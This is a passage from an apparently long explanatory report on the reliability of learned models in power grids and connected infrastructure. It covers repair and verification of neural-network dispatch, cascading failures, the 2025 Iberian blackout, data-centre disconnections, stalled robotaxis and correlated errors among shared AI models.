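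The repair produced permitted settings in every test case for all three networks. An answer took 64–70 milliseconds on average, including any repair, compared with 220 for the conventional solver. That is about three times faster, far below the thousandfold gains reported for unchecked networks. The search does not take cost into account and is not guaranteed to succeed within 40 attempts.

Bhan and colleagues tested a different repair on grids of up to 10,000 buses. A solver looks for the permitted plan closest to the neural network's answer, without trying to minimise cost. On the largest grid it succeeded in all 100 test cases, at a cost 0.57% above the optimum. The researchers also proved that if the neural network's answer is near enough to the best plan, there is a single closest permitted plan and it lies in the correct region. Operators will find it hard to confirm that the answer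 is near enough without already knowing the best plan.

Another option is to send failed answers to the conventional solver, which gives

*average time = time for model and check + share of failures × solver time*

If the model and check took one second on the Texas test grid and 1% of answers failed the check, the average time would be 1.2 seconds. If every answer failed during heavy demand and the solver needed 83 seconds, the average would be 84 seconds. That is one second longer than using the solver alone, at the time when speed matters most.

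### Bounds on the worst violation

Random tests can miss rare failures. Even if none of 5,000 test cases breaks a limit, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. For a program that runs every five minutes, that would be about 63 failures a year.

Formal verification considers a range of inputs at once. In a simple example, a network calculates the flow on a line by subtracting one internal quantity from another. As demand varies, the first ranges from 500 to 700 and the second from 100 to 200. The flow cannot exceed 700 − 100 = 600, so a 600 MW line is safe for every level of demand in the range. This bound may be too cautious, because if both quantities peak together, the flow is then only 500. Verification software can tighten the bound by dividing the range of demand into smaller parts and checking each.

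Giraud and colleagues calculated such bounds during training and added them to the penalty. They then checked the trained networks with a slower, more precise method. On the 57-bus grid, they could rule out line overloads for the networks that predict voltages. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on the worst voltage violation fell from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage.

A violation of 0.35 would still be far outside the normal range, as grids usually hold voltage within about 10% of its nominal value. The original figure of 53 probably reflects how hard the ordinary network was to verify more than how badly it would behave, because its worst voltage violation in the 5,000 random tests was 0.01. The network trained with bounds had a worst violation of 0.05 in those tests, so its true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35.

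The guarantee also covers only demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level on a grid with a fixed layout, so it would not apply if a storm pushed demand to 110% or brought down a line. It applies to the voltages that the network predicts, and the real voltages could differ. On the 793-bus grid, the predicted voltages implied power deliveries that differed from actual demand by about 15% at the average customer bus.

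| Remedy | What it guarantees | Largest test grid |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties in training | Nothing about an individual answer | 10,000 buses, with a repair afterwards |
| Repair and check | The answer meets the modelled limits if the repair succeeds | 10,000 buses |
| Formal bounds | A maximum violation, within a stated range of demand and for one layout | 793 buses |

### Line outages and unfamiliar grids

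When a line fails, power takes different routes, and a model trained on the intact grid may no longer give usable answers. *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested this on a 118-bus grid with single components out of service. The paper's model starts from the simplified solution, which already accounts for the outage, and learns only the correction. Without training on outages, its answers were about four times closer to meeting the limits than those of two comparison models. Training the comparison models on outages brought their answers more than twenty times closer to the limits than before. These figures measure distance from the limits, not how many answers would have been safe to use.

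Training a controller on each possible outage individually is practical, but covering combinations of outages is much harder. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so 17,205 different pairs of lines could fail. Real events can involve more than two outages, and PJM had to deal with 16 after the 2022 derecho.

Bhan and colleagues trained their network on 54 grids so that it could adapt to new ones, then tested it on a 10,000-bus grid that was not in the training set. When the solver started from the network's answers, it finished none of the 100 test cases within 600 steps, although it solved all 100 from a standard starting point. After further training on 100 solved examples from that grid, the network's answers let the solver finish 90% of cases within 87 steps instead of 295. On a 6,470-bus grid, the same extra training brought almost no gain in speed.

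### Trial and error, and language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a score for the results of its actions, so it does not need solved examples. Agents that learned this way from scratch did poorly in the earlier scheduling test, but other researchers have applied the method to emergencies, where a conventional calculation may be too slow.

In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to interrupt cascading failures by deliberately disconnecting lines. In past cascades, 10 to 20 minutes typically passed between one group of outages and the next, which leaves time to act. At each stage the agent can disconnect one line or do nothing. In simulations on 14-bus and 118-bus grids, these disconnections reduced the risk of a cascade, and a small set of lines accounted for most of the useful actions.

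The agent is penalised about one point for each further line that fails, one for each further stage of the cascade, and a fraction of a point equal to the share of demand cut off. Cutting off half of all customers' demand in one stage therefore loses the agent fewer points than the failure of one line. The designers could change the weights, but as with penalties in other kinds of training, no choice of weights guarantees that the agent will respect a limit.

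There is less evidence on language models. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a system that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed to support control-room decisions. The report discusses using it with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the grid. Simulation could catch an overload in a proposed plan before anyone carried it out, much as a power-flow check does for a neural network. The report surveys possible uses and obstacles, and calls for rigorous testing and human oversight.

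An instruction to a language model is an even weaker safeguard than a penalty. Dai and colleagues point out that prompts are not enforceable constraints. Telling a model never to exceed 600 MW makes an overload less likely, but only a separate check can block one.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A learned controller could run the grid in ordinary conditions and hand over to a simpler, verified controller when conditions leave a safe region. This region has to be smaller than the set of conditions in which every limit holds, because the simpler controller needs enough time and spare capacity to keep the grid within its limits after it takes over. For a single line,

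*highest safe flow at handover = limit − fastest rise per minute × minutes needed to detect and respond*

If a line's limit is 600 MW, its flow rises by at most 20 MW a minute, and handing over from the learned controller to a simpler one takes five minutes to have an effect, the handover must begin at 500 MW. If a storm makes the flow rise by 40 MW a minute, it will reach 700 MW before the simpler controller can stop it. Starting the handover at 400 MW would prevent this, but the simpler controller would then take over on many ordinary days. The designer has to estimate the fastest rise from past data, so the safeguard, like the learned controller, can fail when conditions differ from those in the data. When a line fails, the flow on neighbouring lines jumps at once, too fast for the handover to help, which is why the N-1 rule requires spare capacity in advance.

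In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect dangerous changes. Their software learns from records of safe operation how conditions such as demand relate to the grid's stability. It converts each set of conditions into numbers that, during safe operation, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the numbers from a new batch bunch together too much, it raises an alarm. The team set the threshold to limit false alarms and tested the method on data from a simulated 39-bus grid, among other systems.

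The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that stable and unstable conditions each produce the same pattern of numbers after the change as before it. The researchers found that small departures from this assumption did not change the test's decisions. A new kind of danger might cause a larger departure. The method also needs a batch of observations, so it is better suited to detecting a seasonal change in demand than a sudden fault.

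A more sensitive alarm would warn earlier but raise more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that ran every five minutes would raise about 14 a day, and staff might start to ignore them. Dai and colleagues recommend that designers give a system more autonomy only after tying each safety requirement to a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to handle problems.

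If the repair step in Afrin and Ardakanian's software cannot find permitted settings in 40 attempts, it reports a failure, which could automatically start the conventional solver. But the software checks settings against the same demand figures and grid map that the learned model uses. If the map shows a failed line as still in service, the check can approve settings that overload the remaining lines.

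### Tests before a control room

As well as being accurate, a control-room tool must give staff a clear message, be available around the clock and let them take manual control if it malfunctions, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). NERC has since published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, which notes the rush of new products and the growing complexity of the grid, according to the American Public Power Association.

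One cautious way to test a learned controller is to run it alongside the existing program. Both receive the same live data, but only the existing program controls the plants, and engineers compare the two sets of decisions. Running both every five minutes for a year gives about 105,000 comparisons. If the learned controller breaks no limits in any of them, its true failure rate is probably below three a year, provided that the runs are independent and the next year is similar. Neither assumption is safe, because consecutive runs resemble each other and a mild year has no storm as severe as Winter Storm Elliott.

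Such a trial also cannot show how the learned controller's errors would build up, because every five minutes the controller starts from a grid that the existing program has kept in good condition. In real use, it would start from the grid left by its own last decision. Engineers can study this only in a simulation that lets the learned controller act, with record demand and several lines out of service.

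The tests should include emergencies with no acceptable plan. Liu and colleagues followed common practice in keeping only cases that the conventional solver could solve. A network trained only on solvable cases will still return a full set of plant settings when there is too little power to meet demand, as there was in some places during Winter Storm Elliott. Engineers therefore need to confirm that the check rejects those settings and alerts the operator in time to choose which customers to disconnect.

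## How does a wrong forecast become a cascading failure?

A schedule checked against the wrong demand forecast can leave a grid vulnerable to cascading failure. Suppose three identical 100 MW lines supply a city. Forecast demand is 198 MW, or 66 MW on each line. If one line fails, the other two will carry 99 MW each, so the plan satisfies the N-1 rule.

Demand turns out to be 210 MW. Each line carries 70 MW, well below its limit, and the city's supply is unaffected. If one line now fails, the other two must carry 105 MW each. If protective equipment then disconnects one of those, the last line must carry all 210 MW and disconnects too, leaving the city without power. Under-forecasting demand by about 6% has removed the protection that the N-1 rule normally gives.

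With *n* equal lines, the rule holds only while

*flow on each line ≤ limit × (n − 1) ÷ n*

Three 100 MW lines can each safely carry at most 66.7 MW, so the plan had less than 1 MW to spare on each line. Demand just over 1% above the forecast was enough to break the rule. The cheapest plans often leave this little margin. PJM's forecast error on the first day of Winter Storm Elliott was 7%.

Control-room software partly protects against this. Every few minutes, it uses live measurements to recalculate what would happen if each line failed, so the operator would probably see a warning of 105 MW before any line failed. But if the low forecast left a slow-starting plant off, the operator can only disconnect some customers in advance or accept the risk. Real lines can also carry a small overload for several minutes while they heat up, which gives the operator a little more time than the example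 suggests.

The collapse also requires a line failure and a bad forecast in the same hour. Suppose the forecast is bad enough in 5% of hours, and a line fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once every 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. But storms both damage lines and spoil forecasts. If half of all line failures happen in the badly forecast hours, the two coincide about four times a year. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for equipment, where correlation among the first outages can change the risk of a blackout considerably, even when the network stays the same.

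### Orders that grow on the way to the farm

Food supply chains have no lines to overload, but a small change in demand can still grow as it passes from one company to the next. Suppose a shop, a warehouse and a packing house each keep one week's stock and expect next week's demand to match this week's. When demand rises, each company replaces what it has sold and also raises its stock to the new level:

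*order = this week's demand + (this week's demand − last week's demand)*

Customers have been buying 100 crates of lettuce a week. In week 2 they start buying 110, and they continue at that level. If every order arrives in full, the orders are:

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Warehouse orders | Packing house orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
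| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Customers changed their buying once, by 10%, but orders to the growers rose by 80% and then fell a week later to a third of that higher level. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Every company followed its rule correctly, but the warehouse and the packing house mistook one-off orders to top up someone else's stock for lasting demand.

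The swing depends on how much stock the companies hold. If they hold half a week's stock instead of a week's, each step multiplies the first jump by 1.5 instead of 2, and the growers' orders peak at 134 crates. Fast deliveries let a shop hold less stock, so they also reduce the bullwhip effect.

The size of the swings also depends on how quickly the forecasts adapt. If each company moves its forecast only 30% of the way towards the latest demand, the growers' orders peak at 122. A forecasting model that adjusts quickly is useful at the start of a lockdown, but in this chain it makes the swings larger.

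Companies can also share data. If the warehouse and the packing house set their stock levels from what customers buy rather than from the orders they receive, the peak falls from 180 crates to 140, but they then share any error in the sales forecast.

A grower who receives a surprising order for 180 crates has time to phone the packing house and ask why, but grid operators may have only seconds to react.

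### What the Iberian blackout required

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. It was also the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), an investigation organised by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

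Grid operators hold voltage down with equipment that absorbs "reactive power", power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Late that morning, power began to oscillate across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures reduced the flow on the lines and so raised the voltage.

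Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltage dipped during the oscillations. Staff had to reconnect them manually. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
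| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three events removed 2,010 MW, about 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and made more plants disconnect.

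Several weaknesses let this continue. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room for the voltage to rise before plants disconnected to protect themselves. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants did not meet the requirements for absorbing it, and many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

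Automatic systems then cut off customers, which is the standard defence when a grid has too little power, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may even have made the collapse worse, because cutting demand reduces the flow on the lines, which raises the voltage.

The panel traced the blackout to a combination of physical conditions, plant settings and operating rules. Its list of causes includes no machine-learning model and no wrong demand forecast. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, blamed voltage control and said that renewables were not the problem, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

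A wrong forecast could create a similarly thin margin, for example by leaving too few voltage-controlling plants running. It would cause a national blackout only if, as in Spain, plants also disconnected in ways that made the problem worse, remedies took effect more slowly than the failure spread, and the automatic defence was designed for a different emergency.

### Two theories of collapse

Physicists have proposed general explanations for why large networks sometimes collapse. One concerns networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled two networks, pairing each node of one with a node of the other so that neither could work without its partner. They first removed nodes at random. They then removed the partners of the lost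 nodes, followed by every node cut off from the largest remaining cluster in its network, and repeated these two steps until no more nodes failed.

For two large random networks with an average of *k* links per node, the share of nodes *P* that survives is the largest solution of

*P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²*

where *p* is the share left after the initial failures. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, an initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of the nodes working, and an initial loss of 39% leaves none. A single network that lost 39% of its nodes would still have 54% working, and it would not collapse completely until the initial loss reached 75%. Coupling therefore makes the networks weaker and also makes the collapse abrupt, with little gradual decline to warn anyone.

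The model fits real grids poorly. A power station can often keep running when its control computer fails, and a computer centre with batteries can survive a power cut, so the dependence is rarely total. Parts of a grid that separate from the rest can sometimes supply themselves, although the model counts them as failed. Conversely, a power line can overload while still fully connected. *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)* (Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani, 2026) similarly criticises models based only on a network's layout for often overlooking each asset's own resilience and strategic importance. Real cascades also begin with losses far smaller than 39%, as in Spain, where the cascade began with the loss of 355 MW.

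Models in which nodes carry a load are closer to the three-line example. In *TANGCO* (Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan, 2026), each failing node divides its load equally among its neighbours, which fail in the next round if they exceed their capacity. *TANGCO* trains a neural network to allocate a fixed amount of spare capacity among the nodes. On a map of the US grid, with initial failures ranging from none to half of the nodes, an average of 2.2% of nodes survived with the best hand-designed rule and 4.2% with a version of the neural network trained on artificial networks. Such near-total collapse suggests that the model is too pessimistic about real grids, where power flows divide according to the lines' electrical properties and operators can cut off some customers to save the rest.

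Irsoy and colleagues trained their network for random failures and did not study deliberate attacks. That choice illustrates the other theory, which Carlson and Doyle (1999) set out in *Highly optimized tolerance*. They argued that a designer with limited resources will protect a system against the shocks that experience suggests are likely. The system then handles those shocks very well but is fragile to design flaws and unexpected shocks.

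Suppose a utility has 100 MW of batteries to divide between two towns that cannot share power. Each heatwave raises demand by 80 MW in one of the towns, and nine times out of ten it is the northern one. An optimiser puts 80 MW in the north and 20 MW in the south. This leaves no shortage when a heatwave hits the north and a 60 MW shortage when one hits the south, so the average shortage is 6 MW per heatwave. An equal split would leave a 30 MW shortage every time. If the climate shifts and six heatwaves in ten hit the south, the average shortage under the optimised plan rises to 36 MW, while the equal split still leaves 30 MW.

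Spain's automatic load shedding fits this description because it suited a power shortage but could not help with high voltage. But no single designer optimised the European grid against a known list of shocks. Companies and regulators built it up over decades, and they added margins out of caution as well as calculation. Carlson and Doyle also used their theory to explain why the sizes of disasters, which vary widely, follow a regular statistical pattern. Other theories predict a similar pattern, so records of blackout sizes are not enough to tell which theory is right. The theory is more useful as a warning that an optimiser will look better than it is if engineers test it only on the shocks for which they tuned it.

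### Data centres that suddenly leave the grid

Forecasting models run in data centres, which need electricity, so the grid and its software depend on each other, somewhat like the coupled networks. The effect of a power cut on forecasting is fairly weak, because data centres have batteries and generators, and grid operators have fallbacks for a missing schedule. Regulators worry more about effects in the other direction.

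On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its most serious kind of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It covers "computational loads", which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), within seconds such customers had sharply cut their own demand and power had oscillated, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that the alert was the third of its kind in NERC's history and followed unexpected disconnections on both the eastern and Texas grids.

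A brief fault, such as a branch touching a power line, can make voltage dip for a fraction of a second. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that a data centre's backup power supplies and protective controls can respond by cutting its demand or disconnecting it from the grid faster than many planning models and operating procedures allow for. Power plants are then suddenly producing more power than is being used, so frequency and voltage rise.

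Suppose ten data centres in one area each use 150 MW. A planner who treats each as a separate component prepares for the loss of 150 MW. If all ten disconnect in response to the same voltage dip, the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand at once. The demand forecast for that hour may have been almost perfect, but it only estimated how much power the data centres would use, not how they would react to a fault.

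NERC asks grid companies to look for such combined losses in their studies. It also asks them to obtain data centres' protection settings, test new sites where possible at voltages 10% above and below normal, install fault recorders, and set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. These actions are not mandatory, but companies had to report on their progress by 3 August. Through an earlier, less serious alert, NERC had found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers.

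Little of this depends on AI itself, which matters mainly because it adds large data centres to the grid. A cryptocurrency mine with the same power supplies could disconnect in the same way. None of NERC's seven actions concerns the loss of a grid operator's own forecasting software, so a power cut that disables forecasts and then worsens without them remains a prediction.

### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

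Power failures spread to other services that rely on learned models. Faraji and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 past disasters that found electric power was the most pivotal starting point for cascades between infrastructures. In a small example on 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025).

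The power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's remote staff to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which remote help presumably relies on.

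SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so the larger figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. They also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, so the disruption that the grid failure caused on the streets hindered the response to that failure.

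Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute from robotaxis and normally receive 20, but a power cut raises the number to 150. The backlog then grows by 50 a minute, so after ten minutes 500 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue. Meanwhile, the stopped cars hold up traffic, including other robotaxis. Stanford CIS notes that staff may need to move particular cars before others, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

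The number of people available to support the software seems to have been a bigger problem than its driving ability. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but cars that send fewer requests will also make more mistakes without anyone checking.

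### Gartner's prediction for 2028

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster said the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's main example, a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off customers across a region or a whole country.

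The mechanism is plausible because automatic load shedding already acts without human approval, and a wrong setting in many protective devices helped to bring down the Iberian grid. But Gartner assumes that modern grids rely on AI for real-time balancing, whereas ERCOT and PJM mostly use learned models for forecasts and advice. For Gartner's example to come true by 2028, an operator would have to let a learned model directly control load shedding across most of a country, without the hard limits that would normally block a bad instruction.

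Gartner's announcement gives no method, probability or definition of a shutdown. An hour-long regional power cut might count, as might a failure of ordinary software that happened to include a learned component. According to TechTarget's *Gartner*, Voster also wrote the research behind a 2021 prediction that by 2025 attackers would have turned industrial control systems into weapons that harm or kill people. The 2026 announcement does not mention how that prediction turned out, which would have helped readers judge the new one.

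CybersecAsia reports that critics object to the missing method and consider ordinary failures of governance a greater danger than AI. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, says one misconfiguration can spread through the automated accounts that connect AI systems to other software if nobody controls what those accounts may do. His company sells security software, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but CybersecAsia's main example supports the general point. In 2021 ransomware infected the office systems of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, and the operators shut down the pipeline as a precaution.

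The critics and Gartner disagree less than they seem to, since letting a misplaced decimal point reach a national grid untested is a failure of governance. No published evidence supports the prediction's date or certainty, but much of Gartner's advice would be sensible even if the prediction were wrong. Gartner recommends testing changes on a simulated copy of the infrastructure, keeping a way to reverse them, and giving authorised operators a "kill-switch". Testing deserves priority because failures can spread too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault and use a kill-switch. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the separation from France.

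## What changes when many operators share a model or a supplier?

Operators that share a forecasting model can all make the same error at the same time. This is called a common-mode failure, and unlike most of the failures described so far, it doesn't have to spread from one part of a system to the next. An operator might cope with its own error by drawing on a neighbour's spare power or stock, but neighbours that have made the same error may have none to spare.

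### How shared errors add up

Suppose ten grid operators each forecast demand with a typical error of 100 MW. If their errors are unrelated, some forecasts will be too high while others are too low, and the total error is typically about 316 MW. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the total is typically about 906 MW. Both figures come from the formula

*typical total error = σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)*

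Here σ is one operator's typical error (a standard deviation), n is the number of operators, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two operators' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. Inside the square root, n(n − 1) counts each pair of operators twice. For ten operators, n is 10 and n(n − 1) is 90, so even a weak correlation noticeably increases the total error. With ρ at 0.1, the total is 436 MW.

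As with the shops' central safety stock, pooling reserves saves less when errors are correlated. To keep the risk of a shortage at 5%, ten operators acting alone would hold about 1,645 MW in total. If they pooled their reserves and their errors were uncorrelated, 520 MW would be enough. With a correlation of 0.8, they would need about 1,490 MW, so pooling would save less than a tenth.

A shared model can reduce every operator's forecast error and still increase their combined error. Suppose a new model cuts the error of each of ten operators from 100 to 70 MW but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.8. The combined error rises from 316 to 634 MW. However, operators' errors are rarely uncorrelated before they share a model, because one cold front can cross several regions. If the correlation was already 0.5, the new model would reduce the combined error from 742 to 634 MW.

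The harm from sharing a model or supplier depends on how similar the operators' errors were before they shared it. Errors can be very similar even without a shared model, as when most operators underestimated demand during Winter Storm Elliott.

### Four layers that operators can share

| Shared layer | What a fault could do | Evidence of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Give different models similar errors | Strong for AI weather models, many of which learn from ERA5 |
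| Base model, which companies adapt for their own products | Put the same mistakes into many products | Tests of language models, mostly outside infrastructure |
| Software vendor | Send one bad update to every customer, or stop serving them all | Customer lists, which do not give market shares |
| Cloud region, a group of data centres in one area | Stop all the software that runs there | Very little |

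The evidence is weakest for the last two layers. Blue Yonder's customers include several competing British supermarkets, but its customer list doesn't show which of them use the same forecasting product. Operators that buy from different vendors can still depend on the same cloud region. ERCOT's security standards restrict its use of the cloud, though traders in its market may not face the same restrictions. Faults in these two layers often leave operators with no output, as in the outages covered in the next section. Faults in training data or a base model are more likely to produce wrong outputs that look normal.

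Different weather models can depend on the same data. The four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested had different designs, but all of them were trained on ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes a comparison of AI climate models in which every participant must train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The organisers also score the models against ERA5, though they acknowledge that observations poorly constrain some of its variables, such as rainfall.

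Scoring a model against its own training record can hide faults in that record. Wessel and colleagues tested a version of Google's GenCast trained only on ERA5. It missed far fewer extremes than the physics-based ensemble when checked against ERA5, but about as many when checked against ECMWF's operational analysis. The two datasets also differ in resolution, so errors in ERA5 need not explain the gap. Faults in the shared record can still be found. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes one in its near-ground temperatures that an AI weather model helped researchers find.

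In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the errors of ten AI weather models are. They ran each model from 30 starting dates and looked mainly at the large-scale pressure pattern. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.51 one day ahead and 0.60 seven days ahead. On the first day, about half of the squared error was common to all ten models, compared with a tenth if ten equally good models had unrelated errors.

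Garg and colleagues attribute most of the common error to the unpredictability of the atmosphere. They may be right, but their study can't separate the effect of difficult weather from that of shared data, because all ten models learned mainly from ERA5 and started their forecasts from the same ERA5 data, and there was no physics-based model for comparison. The correlations also describe different models forecasting the same weather. Operators in distant regions would have less similar errors even if they all used one model.

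Agreement between models trained on the same record can also create false confidence. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found that the AI climate models in the AIMIP comparison differed from one another less than conventional climate models do, and produced less natural variability. The AI models matched the ERA5 reanalysis better overall but understated the uncertainty. The climate simulations covered decades, so the size of the effect may differ for forecasts of next week's weather.

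### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have little role in balancing grids today, but they are the base models that researchers have compared most thoroughly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Operators who each buy the best model available may therefore end up with similar errors.

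Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a plausible wrong option will attract even models that have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the agreement between each pair of models with how strongly the wrong options attract other models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tests a task closer to operational forecasting. Spiro asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the ten-operator example. Spiro gives 0.1–0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters and describes the three models as a single oracle with some noise.

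That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each answer 30% or 70% at random, and half of the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, although they share no information or beliefs. The correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show how much switching to another company's model would help. The models studied are also much less capable than current ones.

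Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, and found no significant effect. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it can't rule out an effect of that size.

Averaging many models helps little if they make the same mistakes. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined a combined forecast of infectious disease. The forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, but would have had 97% less if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated. It was barely better than the best single model, because most of the models belonged to a few families with nearly identical errors.

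A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

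Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can rationally choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it.

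For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 points to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors (the Mallows model), the average results are:

| Choice | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.4 |
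| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than before. The firm that hires second then takes the next name on a shared ranking that may contain errors, whereas an independent ranking would give it a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on losses from monoculture in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that the analogy with farming isn't enough to show that monoculture is bad, and they doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

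In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms ranked applicants with randomly chosen language models and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But if every firm had ranked the applicants perfectly, 75% would have got none, so a high rate of rejection by every firm doesn't by itself prove that the models were wrong.

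The theory applies to infrastructure where operators compete for the same opportunity. Suppose ten companies each own a 100 MW battery that can run for one hour, and the grid needs 500 MW from them at 7 p.m. and 500 MW at 8 p.m. If all ten use the same forecast, which predicts the highest price at 7 p.m., they may all sell then and leave the grid 500 MW short an hour later. If each company tossed a coin to choose its hour, the average shortage would be about 123 MW. A real market would reduce the problem, because the price at 8 p.m. would rise and some owners would wait for it. Similarly, lorry drivers who use the same traffic forecast can crowd a road that was predicted to be quiet.

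### RAND's game between generators and their customers

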